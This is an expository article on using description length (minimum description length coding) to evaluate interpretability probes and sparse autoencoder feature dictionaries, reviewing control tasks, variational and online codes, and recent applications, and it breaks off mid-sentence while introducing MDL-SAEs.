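# Description length as a criterion for interpretability probes and feature dictionaries

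## Probes, feature dictionaries and code length

Description length, or code length, is the number of bits it takes to send data under an agreed coding scheme. Statisticians have used it since the late 1970s to choose between models that fit the same data. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, also use it. They train small classifiers, called probes, to read a property such as "this word is a noun" from a network's internal activity. They also train feature dictionaries, which are long lists of directions whose sparse sums reconstruct that activity. With either method, many answers fit about equally well, and one proposal is to prefer the one with the shortest code.

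Some researchers think a short code identifies real structure in the network. Others argue that code length depends on the decoder and how much data it has, or that the features are products of the extraction method, so ranking them by length reveals little about the network.

### Probes

A network turns each input into a series of vectors, layer by layer. An activation is the vector it computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch. A representation is a layer's activations, taken as an encoding of the input. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a representation, with the network frozen.

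Part-of-speech tagging is the standard small example. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of grammatically annotated English text, gives each word one of 45 tags. A linear probe takes the activation $h$ for a word, computes 45 scores $Ah + b$, and converts the scores into probabilities. For "cut" in "the cut healed", a good probe puts most of the probability on the noun tag.

However, quite different probes do this equally well. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained three kinds of probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy, and probes with one and two hidden layers both reached 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang then trained the same three probe families (the sets of classifiers from which training may choose) on a control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared,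 so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. The linear probe scored 71.2% on this task, and the other two scored 92.8% and 93.2%. High accuracy from the larger probes is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, since they do nearly as well on random tags.

The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion about the network. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer beat its second on tagging accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had the larger gap between real and control accuracy, 31.4 points to 26.0. Such problems are to be expected because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

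### Feature dictionaries

Unlike a probe, which requires someone to name the property in advance, a feature dictionary needs no labels. A feature here is a direction or small subspace of activation space proposed as one unit of meaning. Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because single neurons are often polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things) and partly because a network may represent more features than a layer has dimensions.

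The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the area, it computes

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are the candidate features. In the basic version $\sigma$ simply replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ while a penalty or a hard limit keeps $z$ sparse. The number of columns in $D$ is the dictionary width, and L0 is the average number of features active on one input.

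The researcher chooses the dictionary's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), it was a set multiple of the activation's dimension. Widths vary greatly between studies. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries with 3,072 features and one with 33.5 million, which Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024. The researcher also controls L0, either directly or through the strength of the penalty. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) explains that L0 became the common stand-in for interpretability because human judgements of a feature are slow to collect and can't be optimised by gradient descent.

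A toy case that Shi and colleagues take from Chanin and colleagues shows that exact reconstruction does not determine the dictionary. Suppose a layer has perpendicular unit directions $a$ for "animal" and $d$ for "dog". Dogs are animals, so the layer produces only three activations: $0$ for no animal, $a$ for a cat, and $a + d$ for a dog. The dictionary $\{a, d\}$ reconstructs all three exactly, using both features for a dog. The dictionary $\{a,\ a+d\}$ does too, if its encoder uses only the second feature for a dog. If the three inputs are equally common, the average L0 is 1 for the first dictionary and 2/3 for the second (own calculation), but the "animal" feature in the sparser dictionary does not activate on dogs. Dictionaries between these two, of the form $\{a,\ d + \delta a\}$, also reconstruct everything exactly for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1.

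The features an SAE finds also depend on the dictionary's width. As width grows, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is known as feature splitting. In one early example, an apostrophe feature gave way to variants for different contexts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore warns against treating an SAE's output as "the" unique feature basis. Like accuracy for probes, reconstruction error and L0 do not fully determine which dictionary to choose.

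### Code length and the price of a model

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain code length through a sender and a receiver. Both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, which she wants to transmit in as few bits as possible. If the two share a model that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a label with probability 1/4 takes two. Confident predictions shorten the code when they are right and lengthen it when they are wrong, since a correct label given probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits and one given probability 0.01 takes 6.6. The Kraft inequality, a result in coding theory, guarantees that a lossless code with these lengths (up to rounding) exists for any probability distribution over a countable set of messages.

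The cost of $n$ labels $y_i$ given activations $x_i$ is the sum

$$L(\text{labels}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which is the cross-entropy loss that engineers already minimise when they train a classifier. The natural yardstick is a uniform code that ignores the activations and spends $\log_2 K$ bits on each of $K$ possible labels, or about 5.5 bits per word for 45 tags.

So far we have assumed that the receiver already has the model. Code length would then be useless as a criterion, because a probe that had memorised every label would give each one probability 1, and the labels would take zero bits to send. The sender therefore has to transmit the probe too. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the two-part code, which adds the bits for the model to the bits for the labels: $L(\text{total}) = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{labels given model})$. The minimum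 description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, state the principle more broadly, saying that the best explanation of some data is the one that provides its shortest description.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between probe size and accuracy. A sender has 100 tokens to label as noun or not noun, and each token's activation has four numbers. She can use a linear probe with 4 weights, which gets 90 labels right and always assigns probability 0.9 to its predicted label, or a two-layer probe with 20 weights, which gets 99 right and always assigns 0.99. Sender and receiver have agreed that each weight takes one of 16 equally likely values, so sending each weight takes $-\log_2(1/16) = 4$ bits.

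| Code (own calculation) | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe, one bit per label | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear probe | 16 | 46.9 | 62.9 |
| Two-layer probe | 80 | 8.1 | 88.1 |

The two-layer probe is more accurate, but the linear probe has the shorter total code. The two-layer probe's nine extra correct labels save about 39 bits, while its 16 extra weights add 64. If both probes keep their error rates as the dataset grows, the two-layer probe's total code becomes the shorter one at about 165 labels. At 1,000 labels it is 161 bits, compared with 485 for the linear probe.

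That crossover is typical of MDL. Grünwald and Roos show that for well-behaved statistical models with $k$ parameters, a good code needs about $\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant, beyond the code length of the best fit within the model. The bits needed for each parameter grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the extra bits from a bad fit grow in proportion to it. At $n = 100$ the formula gives 3.3 bits per parameter, so the 4 bits in the example are about right. Neural networks do not satisfy the conditions for this formula, and a plain list of weights is a very wasteful way to send one. Voita and Titov therefore used a variational code, whose length includes the bits for a probability distribution over the weights, and an online code, which sends labels in blocks and never sends the weights.

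### How much the language matters

The 4 bits per weight were a convention. If the sender and receiver had agreed on 16 bits, the same probes would have taken 64 and 320 bits to send, and using no probe would have given the shortest code, even with the same network and labels (own calculation). Grünwald, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, calls MDL with two-part codes "crude" when no single principle guides the design of the codes.

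The classical reply is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. It concerns universal description languages, which can express any computation, as ordinary programming languages can. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $U$ that prints the data $x$. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every $x$,

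$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$, which has a fixed length. Putting it in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the reverse bound. The constant depends on the two languages but not on the data, so its share of the code length shrinks towards zero as the code length grows. When comparing two probes on finite data, the constant may be larger than the difference between their code lengths, which is one reason the theorem gives little protection in practice against the effect of the choice of language.

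### Rate and distortion

Labels come from a short list, so a code can reproduce them exactly. Activations are vectors of real numbers, which no finite code can reproduce exactly in general, so encoding them requires choosing how much error to allow. The allowed error is called the distortion, and the number of bits used per item is called the rate. Code lengths for lossy data mean little unless the distortion is reported with them.

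*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a philosophy paper about whether beliefs exist, illustrates the trade between exact and short descriptions. Dennett printed frames of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety, as a "bar code" of alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, and then added noise. He observed that we want every dot for some purposes, but for others it is enough to know that the frame is bar code with 25% noise, or just that it is bar code.

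Suppose the noise flips a quarter of the dots at random. Sending the bar code and the position of every flipped dot takes about 730 bits beyond the pattern, compared with 900 bits for the raw dots. If the receiver accepts errors in 10% of the dots, Claude Shannon's rate-distortion formula gives a minimum of about 308 bits beyond the pattern (for long sequences, on average). If the receiver accepts errors in 25%, the pattern alone is enough (own calculation).

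For an SAE, the distortion is usually the squared error of the reconstructed activation, and the rate is the number of bits needed to specify which features are active and how strongly. L0 tracks that rate only roughly, because identifying an active feature takes more bits in a wider dictionary. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) instead measures distortion by its effect on the model's behaviour, so that a good lossy code keeps what matters most to the output. The choice of measure can make a large difference. In a 2024 case study by Braun and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, a dictionary trained on squared error used 593 features for a cluster around one direction in which activations varied a great deal, while a dictionary trained to preserve the network's output and later activations used two.

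### Three senses in which a feature can be real

Dennett used his frames to illustrate a criterion for when a pattern is real. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because a general scheme would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and the longest of those names would take 900 bits. For the same reason, the sender must include her probe in the code length.

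Dennett's criterion is deliberately permissive. He imagined two people betting on the next dot in a sequence. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown finds further structure in what Jones treats as noise and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett held that there may be no ground for calling either of them wrong. The same could be true of a narrow dictionary and a wide one. Compression in Dennett's sense can show that each captures a pattern without showing which contains the network's features. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines the traditional justification for the criterion.

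In a stricter sense, a feature is "real" only if it is stable, meaning that it reappears when researchers change settings such as the random seed, dictionary width, sparsity level or text sample. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a related condition for a system's understanding. It treats compression as necessary but insufficient, and also requires the regularities to persist across datasets from the same source.

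The last sense is use, which means that the network's own computation depends on the feature. Testing this requires an intervention, such as deleting the feature from the activations and measuring the change in the output. Reading a feature accurately with a probe is not enough, because even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input available to a linear probe. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text in the Pythia family of language models. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a neuron can detect French well and still matter very little to the larger model.

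An artefact is a result caused by the method's settings rather than by the network under study. It lacks stability or use, but it may still compress the data well. In the toy layer above, $\{a, d\}$ and $\{a,\ a+d\}$ both reconstruct every activation, and the second uses fewer active features. Whether "animal, except dogs" is a unit of the network or a by-product of the sparsity penalty depends on what later layers do with direction $a$ when the input is a dog, and the activations at this layer do not contain that information.

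## The case for code length in probing

Researchers began to score probes by code length because accuracy did not reliably distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, or real labels from random ones. A good score should be clearly higher for the trained network and for the real labels. In 2018 and 2019, several groups found that accuracy often differed by only a few points in these comparisons, and sometimes the difference went the wrong way.

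According to Hewitt and Liang, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that probes tagged parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network as from a trained one. Hewitt and Liang got a similar result when they passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights and trained a probe with one hidden layer on the output. The probe reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for the same kind of probe on ELMo's trained second layer.

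### Tuning the probe

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to choose probes by selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real tags and accuracy on control tags. Their default probe with one hidden layer had 1,000 hidden units and a selectivity of 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off units during training, but it lowered selectivity to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, reducing accuracy on control tags to 80.6% and accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

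The same search was harder on a second task, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The default one-hidden-layer probe did better on these rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%). A penalty on large weights raised its selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy on real grammar to 90.5%. No single setting suited both tasks, so researchers who rely on selectivity must repeat the search for each task.

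Selectivity also assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task, an assumption that later papers questioned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which gets labels from a model by prompting it, reports that its method reached 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The assumption is shaky because a control tag depends only on the word's identity, which a representation usually retains, so control accuracy partly measures how easily a probe can read off that identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks little like natural language, since the best model for it is a pure memoriser.

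Zhang and Bowman had separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe less training data, and Hewitt and Liang had separated real from random tags by making the probe smaller. Voita and Titov noticed that both remedies limited the probe's effort. They proposed counting that effort in the score instead, and gave two ways to do so.

### The variational code

They call the sender Alice and the receiver Bob, and write $x_{1:n}$ for the activations and $y_{1:n}$ for the labels. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probe family with $m$ weights, a prior distribution $\alpha$ over those weights, and a precision $\epsilon$ for each weight. Sending one particular set of weights $\theta^*$ then costs

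$$-\log_2\big(\alpha(\theta^*)\,\epsilon^m\big)$$

bits. With 16 equally likely values per weight, this is the 4 bits per weight of the earlier noun example.

This code is far too long for realistic probes. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that reads ELMo's 1,024-dimensional activations has about 2.07 million weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take 8.3 million bits, whereas a uniform code can send all 950,028 training tags in 5.2 million bits (own calculation).

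Most of those weights don't need to be exact, however. Alice can choose a distribution $\beta$ over the weights, narrow where the value matters and wide where it doesn't, and draw the weights she sends from it. She can even let the bits of some unrelated message decide the draw. Once Bob has decoded the labels he can work out $\beta$ for himself and read that message back, so Alice gets a refund of $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\epsilon^m)$ bits. This is known as the bits-back argument. Subtracting the refund from the original price cancels $\epsilon$ and leaves $\log_2 \beta(\theta) - \log_2 \alpha(\theta)$. The average of that quantity over $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $L_\theta(\text{labels})$ is the cost of the labels under a probe with weights $\theta$, the variational code length is this divergence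 plus the average of that cost over $\beta$:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L_\theta(\text{labels})\big].$$

For example, suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\beta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the first term is 3.3 bits. It falls to 1.2 bits if the probe still works with a standard deviation of 0.5, and to zero if the probe works with any value the prior is likely to produce (own calculation).

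Training minimises $L^{\text{var}}$ directly by adjusting $\beta$. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours sparse weights, so training removes neurons that save fewer bits in encoding the labels than their weights take to encode. The size of the remaining network is a second, more tangible indication of how complicated the rule had to be.

### The online code

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and its training algorithm. She sends a first block of labels with a uniform code. Both of them train a probe on that block, and because they follow the same recipe they get the same probe. Alice uses it to encode the second block, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on them, and there are $S$ blocks and $K$ possible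 labels, the total is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubled the total sent, to 0.2%, 0.4%, and so on up to 50% and then 100%. The last block therefore contains half of all the labels, encoded by a probe trained on the other half.

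In the following made-up example, Alice sends 800 binary labels, once for a real property and once for a control task. The probe learns the real property quickly and the control task slowly.

| Labels (own calculation) | Probe trained on | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing, uniform code | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |
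| 201–400 | first 200 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Total | | 290 | 560 |

A uniform code needs 800 bits, so the compression (uniform length divided by code length) is 2.8 for the real task and 1.4 for the control task. Suppose a probe trained on all 800 labels encodes them at 0.15 bits each on either task, or 120 bits in total, so that its final score is the same for both. Voita and Titov interpret the online code length minus this total as the number of bits needed to describe the model, which is 170 for the real task and 440 for the control task.

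The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and several rounds of training, but it depends more on the agreed training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which applies the same kind of code to fine-tuning, points out that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no explicit penalty for a complex model. A complicated probe therefore lengthens the code only if it learns slowly.

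Both codes have the same floor. Let $H(y)$ be the average cost of the labels for someone who knows how frequent each one is but ignores the activations, and let $I(y;x)$ be the mutual information between labels and activations, which measures how much the activations reveal about the labels. Then for any code of length $L$,

$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}[L] \le I(y;x).$$

A code may therefore be long because the activations lack the information, or because extracting it takes a complicated rule or many examples. Mutual information doesn't measure this difficulty of extraction, but code length does.

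### Real and random tags on ELMo

For their main experiment, Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data, control task and largest default probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and had shown low selectivity. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word vector before the network uses any context. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with code lengths in kilobits.

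| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1 the probe is 5.6 points more accurate on real tags than on random ones, but the variational code for the random tags is five and a half times as long. Averaged over the training set, the code takes about 0.09 bits per word for real tags and 0.5 for random ones, compared with 5.5 for a uniform code (own calculation).

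At layer 0, accuracy is 2.6 points higher on the control task than on the real task, but the code for the real task is much shorter, at 163 kilobits compared with 267. Voita and Titov conclude that description length, not accuracy, is correct at this layer.

A layer-0 vector depends only on the word, and so does a control tag, so layer 0 contains everything needed to assign control tags to words the probe has already seen. It does not contain what is needed to tell the noun "cut" from the verb. The higher control accuracy correctly reflects this difference, but accuracy does not measure how long a rule the probe has to learn. The control rule amounts to a long list of arbitrary word–tag pairs, while the rule for real tags is much shorter, though it makes more mistakes. Code length is therefore the better score for judging whether the vectors are organised by part of speech, which is usually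 what people who train probes want to know.

The sizes of the pruned probes support this reading. Each variational probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. At layer 0, training left 406 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 neurons for real tags, and 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 neurons for control tags. At layer 1, the sizes were 664-55-35 for real tags and 824-272-260 for control tags, and at layer 2 they were 750-75-41 and 815-308-481. The layer-1 probes each started with about 2.07 million weights, which training reduced to 40,000 for real tags and 307,000 for control tags (own calculation). Training found these small probes automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had found by hand that 10 hidden units were enough for real tags.

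Code length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%). The code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart with every seed.

They then varied the probe itself, using one or two hidden layers and widths of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 and 50 units. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the control task for eight of these ten probes and higher on the real task only for the two narrowest. Under both coding methods, the real task had the shorter code for all ten probes. Its variational code length stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits, while the control task's ranged from 254 to 336. The ranking and the real task's code length were thus very stable, but the control task's code length depended on the probe. The comparison also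 covered only one general type of probe and one amount of training data.

Code length does not clearly refute the selectivity result on which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. The real tags have a shorter code at layer 1 (85 kilobits) than at layer 2 (103), which agrees with accuracy, whereas Hewitt and Liang found layer 2 more selective. Subtracting the real code length from the control code length, as selectivity does with accuracies, also favors layer 2, by 509 kilobits to 385 (own calculation). Whether to subtract depends on whether a tag that the probe works out partly from the word's identity should count as something the layer represents, which cannot be settled by measuring code length.

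### Trained and random networks

In the second half of their study, Voita and Titov returned to untrained networks. They kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which still mix information from neighbouring words, but in an untrained way. They then probed both the randomized network and the trained ELMo on seven tasks. The results for layer 1 with the online code are below.

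| Task | Accuracy (%), trained / random | Word vectors alone (kbits) | Trained (kbits) | Random (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical dependency | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entity type | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 / 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
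| Relation between nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The trained network has the shorter code on every task. The same holds at layer 2 and under the variational code, except for coreference at layer 2, where the two codes give different results. On part of speech, the trained network is only 2.1 points more accurate, but the random network's code is about 50% longer.

This is weaker evidence against accuracy than the control-task experiment was, because accuracy also puts the trained network first on all seven tasks. Code length mostly makes the gap easier to see. It can also help show how much of a layer's advantage over plain word vectors comes from training. Voita and Titov report that, measured by compression, the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. Measured in bits, the random network achieves 68% of the trained network's saving on grammatical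 dependencies but 9% on semantic roles, and on coreference it does worse than the word vectors alone (own calculation). A fairly short code is therefore possible without any learning above the word vectors, since a word's neighbours are informative even when a network mixes them in at random. Attributing a short code to training still requires a comparison with the untrained network.

Voita and Titov say that description length captures both the quality of a probe and "the amount of effort" needed to achieve it. They also describe it as the strength of the regularity in the representations with respect to the labels. A regularity is strong if a small probe can express it and a few examples can reveal it. They argue that these two conditions reflect the same property because their two codes gave similar results despite measuring effort very differently. They add that the method needs no manual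 search for probe settings.

### Description-length probes in 2025 and 2026

Language models have changed a great deal since ELMo came out in 2018. Recent studies apply the method to other kinds of network, nearly always with the online code.

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, asked whether Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, represents the frequency of a signal. They generated 512-sample pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz and split the frequency range in two repeatedly to obtain seven yes-or-no tasks, such as telling low from high frequencies. They placed linear probes after each of the model's four decoder blocks and after its output layer. To save computation, they updated one probe continuously and replayed older examples to it, rather than retraining from scratch for every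 block of labels. They report results as space saving, $1 - L/L_{\text{uniform}}$, which is 0 when a probe does no better than a uniform code and approaches 1 as the code length approaches 0.

Space saving was close to 1 in all four decoder blocks. It was lower at the output layer, especially for tasks at low frequencies, where accuracy fell as low as 86%. Frequency is therefore easier to read inside the model than at its output. Some individual frequencies, such as 32 Hz, were also hard to classify. Chronos-Bolt reads its input in patches of 16 samples, and in this set-up exactly one cycle of a 32 Hz wave fits into a patch, so every patch looks the same. Pagani and colleagues found these failures by measuring accuracy at each frequency. A single code length for the whole task would not have revealed them. They also erased frequency information from the model to test whether its forecasts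 depended on it, which a short code does not establish.

They tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the shortest code, although Voita and Titov claim that no such search is necessary. The search does little harm to the result, because Alice could tell Bob which combination she used in under 7 bits (own calculation).

Their control doesn't test whether the probe could memorise an arbitrary but consistent rule. They gave each example its own random label, and the resulting codes were no shorter than the uniform one. No code can compress independent, uniformly random labels on average, however powerful the probe, so the result confirms only that they computed the code properly. To test for memorisation of a consistent rule, Hewitt and Liang fixed one random tag for each word.

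Researchers still use controls with that kind of structure alongside description length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC measures ranking quality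 on a scale from 0 to 1. The code length of the real labels alone could not have ruled out position as the explanation.

Space saving and compression contain the same information but can give very different impressions. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a probe can read a person's gender from the activations that several language models compute for short biographies. In the final layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08. (They print the ratio upside down, but their values only make sense as uniform length divided by code length.) It was 11.98 in a version trained on text with gendered terms neutralised, and 20.34 when training on such text came after the original training. Gender remained very easy to read even at 11.98, although the drop in compression could suggest that about half the gender information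 was gone. The code length per label rose from 0.043 to 0.083 bits, compared with 1 bit for a uniform code, so the space saving only fell from 0.96 to 0.92 (own calculation). Space saving can also make a large difference in code length look small. By the same conversion, Voita and Titov's real and control tags at layer 1 have space savings of 0.98 and 0.91, which are both close to 1 even though the code lengths are very different.

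Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that, at some layers near the end of each model, gender was more compressible from a network with random weights than from the trained one. The ordering in Voita and Titov's seven tasks therefore does not always hold. Training may make a property harder to extract at some layers, and without the random baseline an observer would have mistaken the remaining compression for something the network had learned.

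The method can also help locate where in a network a property becomes readable. Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, trained small transformers to inflect words in seven languages and probed them for features of speech sounds, such as whether a consonant is voiced. In Turkish and Hungarian, the vowels of a word tend to share features such as lip rounding, a rule called vowel harmony. Compression was high for harmony in the encoder's output, where each vector can reflect the rest of the word, but in the model's vectors for single sounds, compression of the features involved was not especially high. This fits the task, since harmony is a relation between distant vowels. However, the probes on single sounds compressed features about as well, or better, in models that had learned only to copy words, so those features do not depend on learning to inflect.

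Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied the online code to explanations of a model's answer instead of to its activations. These explanations give each input token an importance score, and the study tested whether the scores reveal if the model relied on a supplied passage or on what it had learned in training. They trained a probe to predict which source the model used from the highest scores alone, and a shorter code means a more informative explanation. They also computed mutual information, but worried that it overfits because it does not penalize complexity. The two measures showed similar trends across five language models, so in that study the complexity penalty made little difference to which explanation methods came out best.

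## The case for code length in choosing a feature dictionary

Researchers still train SAEs for low reconstruction error and sparsity, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and usually judge them by their error and L0. Those who favour code length argue that it accounts for the size of the dictionary, which these two numbers leave out.

### Why low error and low L0 are not enough

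Reconstruction error and L0 both tend to improve as a dictionary gets wider, because the encoder has more features to choose from and can match each activation more closely while using fewer of them. A researcher who judges by these two measures therefore has no reason to stop widening the dictionary. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every activation in the dataset. Its L0 is 1 and its reconstruction is perfect, but it is only a lookup table and doesn't break the activations into parts.

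SAEs in practical use are far from that extreme, but extra width already causes problems. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that larger SAEs reach a lower training loss but often do worse on downstream tasks, becoming less reliable for steering a model or tracing how it processes information.

Doubling a dictionary's width adds one bit to the code for each active feature's index. A wider dictionary therefore has to use few enough active features to make up for its longer indices.

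### Precursors in sparse coding

This way of scoring learned codes is older than SAEs. Zemel and Hinton (1993), in *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, trained an autoencoder to minimise the total number of bits needed to communicate its inputs. That total included the "code-cost", the bits needed to describe the hidden activity for each input. They gave each hidden unit a position in an abstract low-dimensional space and trained the network so that activity formed a bump of a standard shape. A sender can then describe the whole pattern by giving the coordinates of the bump's centre. The code is short even though many units are active at once and L0 is high, so sparsity is only one way to shorten the description of hidden activity.

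Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, used code length to choose the size of a dictionary for images. Their total has three parts:

$$L(\text{image}) = L(\text{error}) + L(\text{coefficients}) + L(\text{dictionary}).$$

For a dictionary with $p$ entries, they use $\log_2 p$ bits to say how many entries, $L_0$, are active in an image patch and $\log_2\binom{p}{L_0}$ bits to say which ones. Each active entry also needs one bit for the sign of its coefficient and more bits for its size. Because pixels are whole numbers, the sender can transmit the remaining error exactly without choosing how much error to tolerate, whereas SAEs require that choice.

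The method learned a dictionary of 250 entries from photographs and used it to compress new photographs from 8 bits per pixel to 4.1. It also removed noise from images almost as well as a method with several hand-tuned settings. On one standard test image, it scored 34.9 or 35.2 decibels, depending on the variant, compared with 35.5 for the tuned method and 32.4 for the best earlier MDL method.

Code length was a less decisive guide to dictionary size. On a single photograph of boats, Ramírez and Sapiro either pruned a large dictionary or grew one from nothing, stopping when the code no longer got shorter. Pruning left 170 entries and a code of 5.13 bits per pixel. Growing gave 34 entries and 5.19 bits, or 20 entries and 5.22 bits with a faster variant. The largest dictionary had more than eight times as many entries as the smallest, but its code was under 2% shorter (own calculation). The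 size selected as optimal depended heavily on where the search began.

### The SAE as a two-part code

Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey applied the principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*, a 2024 workshop paper, and called the result MDL-SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. The sender transmits the coefficients $z$ for each activation, plus the decoder that turns coefficients back into activations. She sends the decoder only once, so its cost per activation shrinks as the dataset grows, and the paper leaves it out. An upper bound on what remains is

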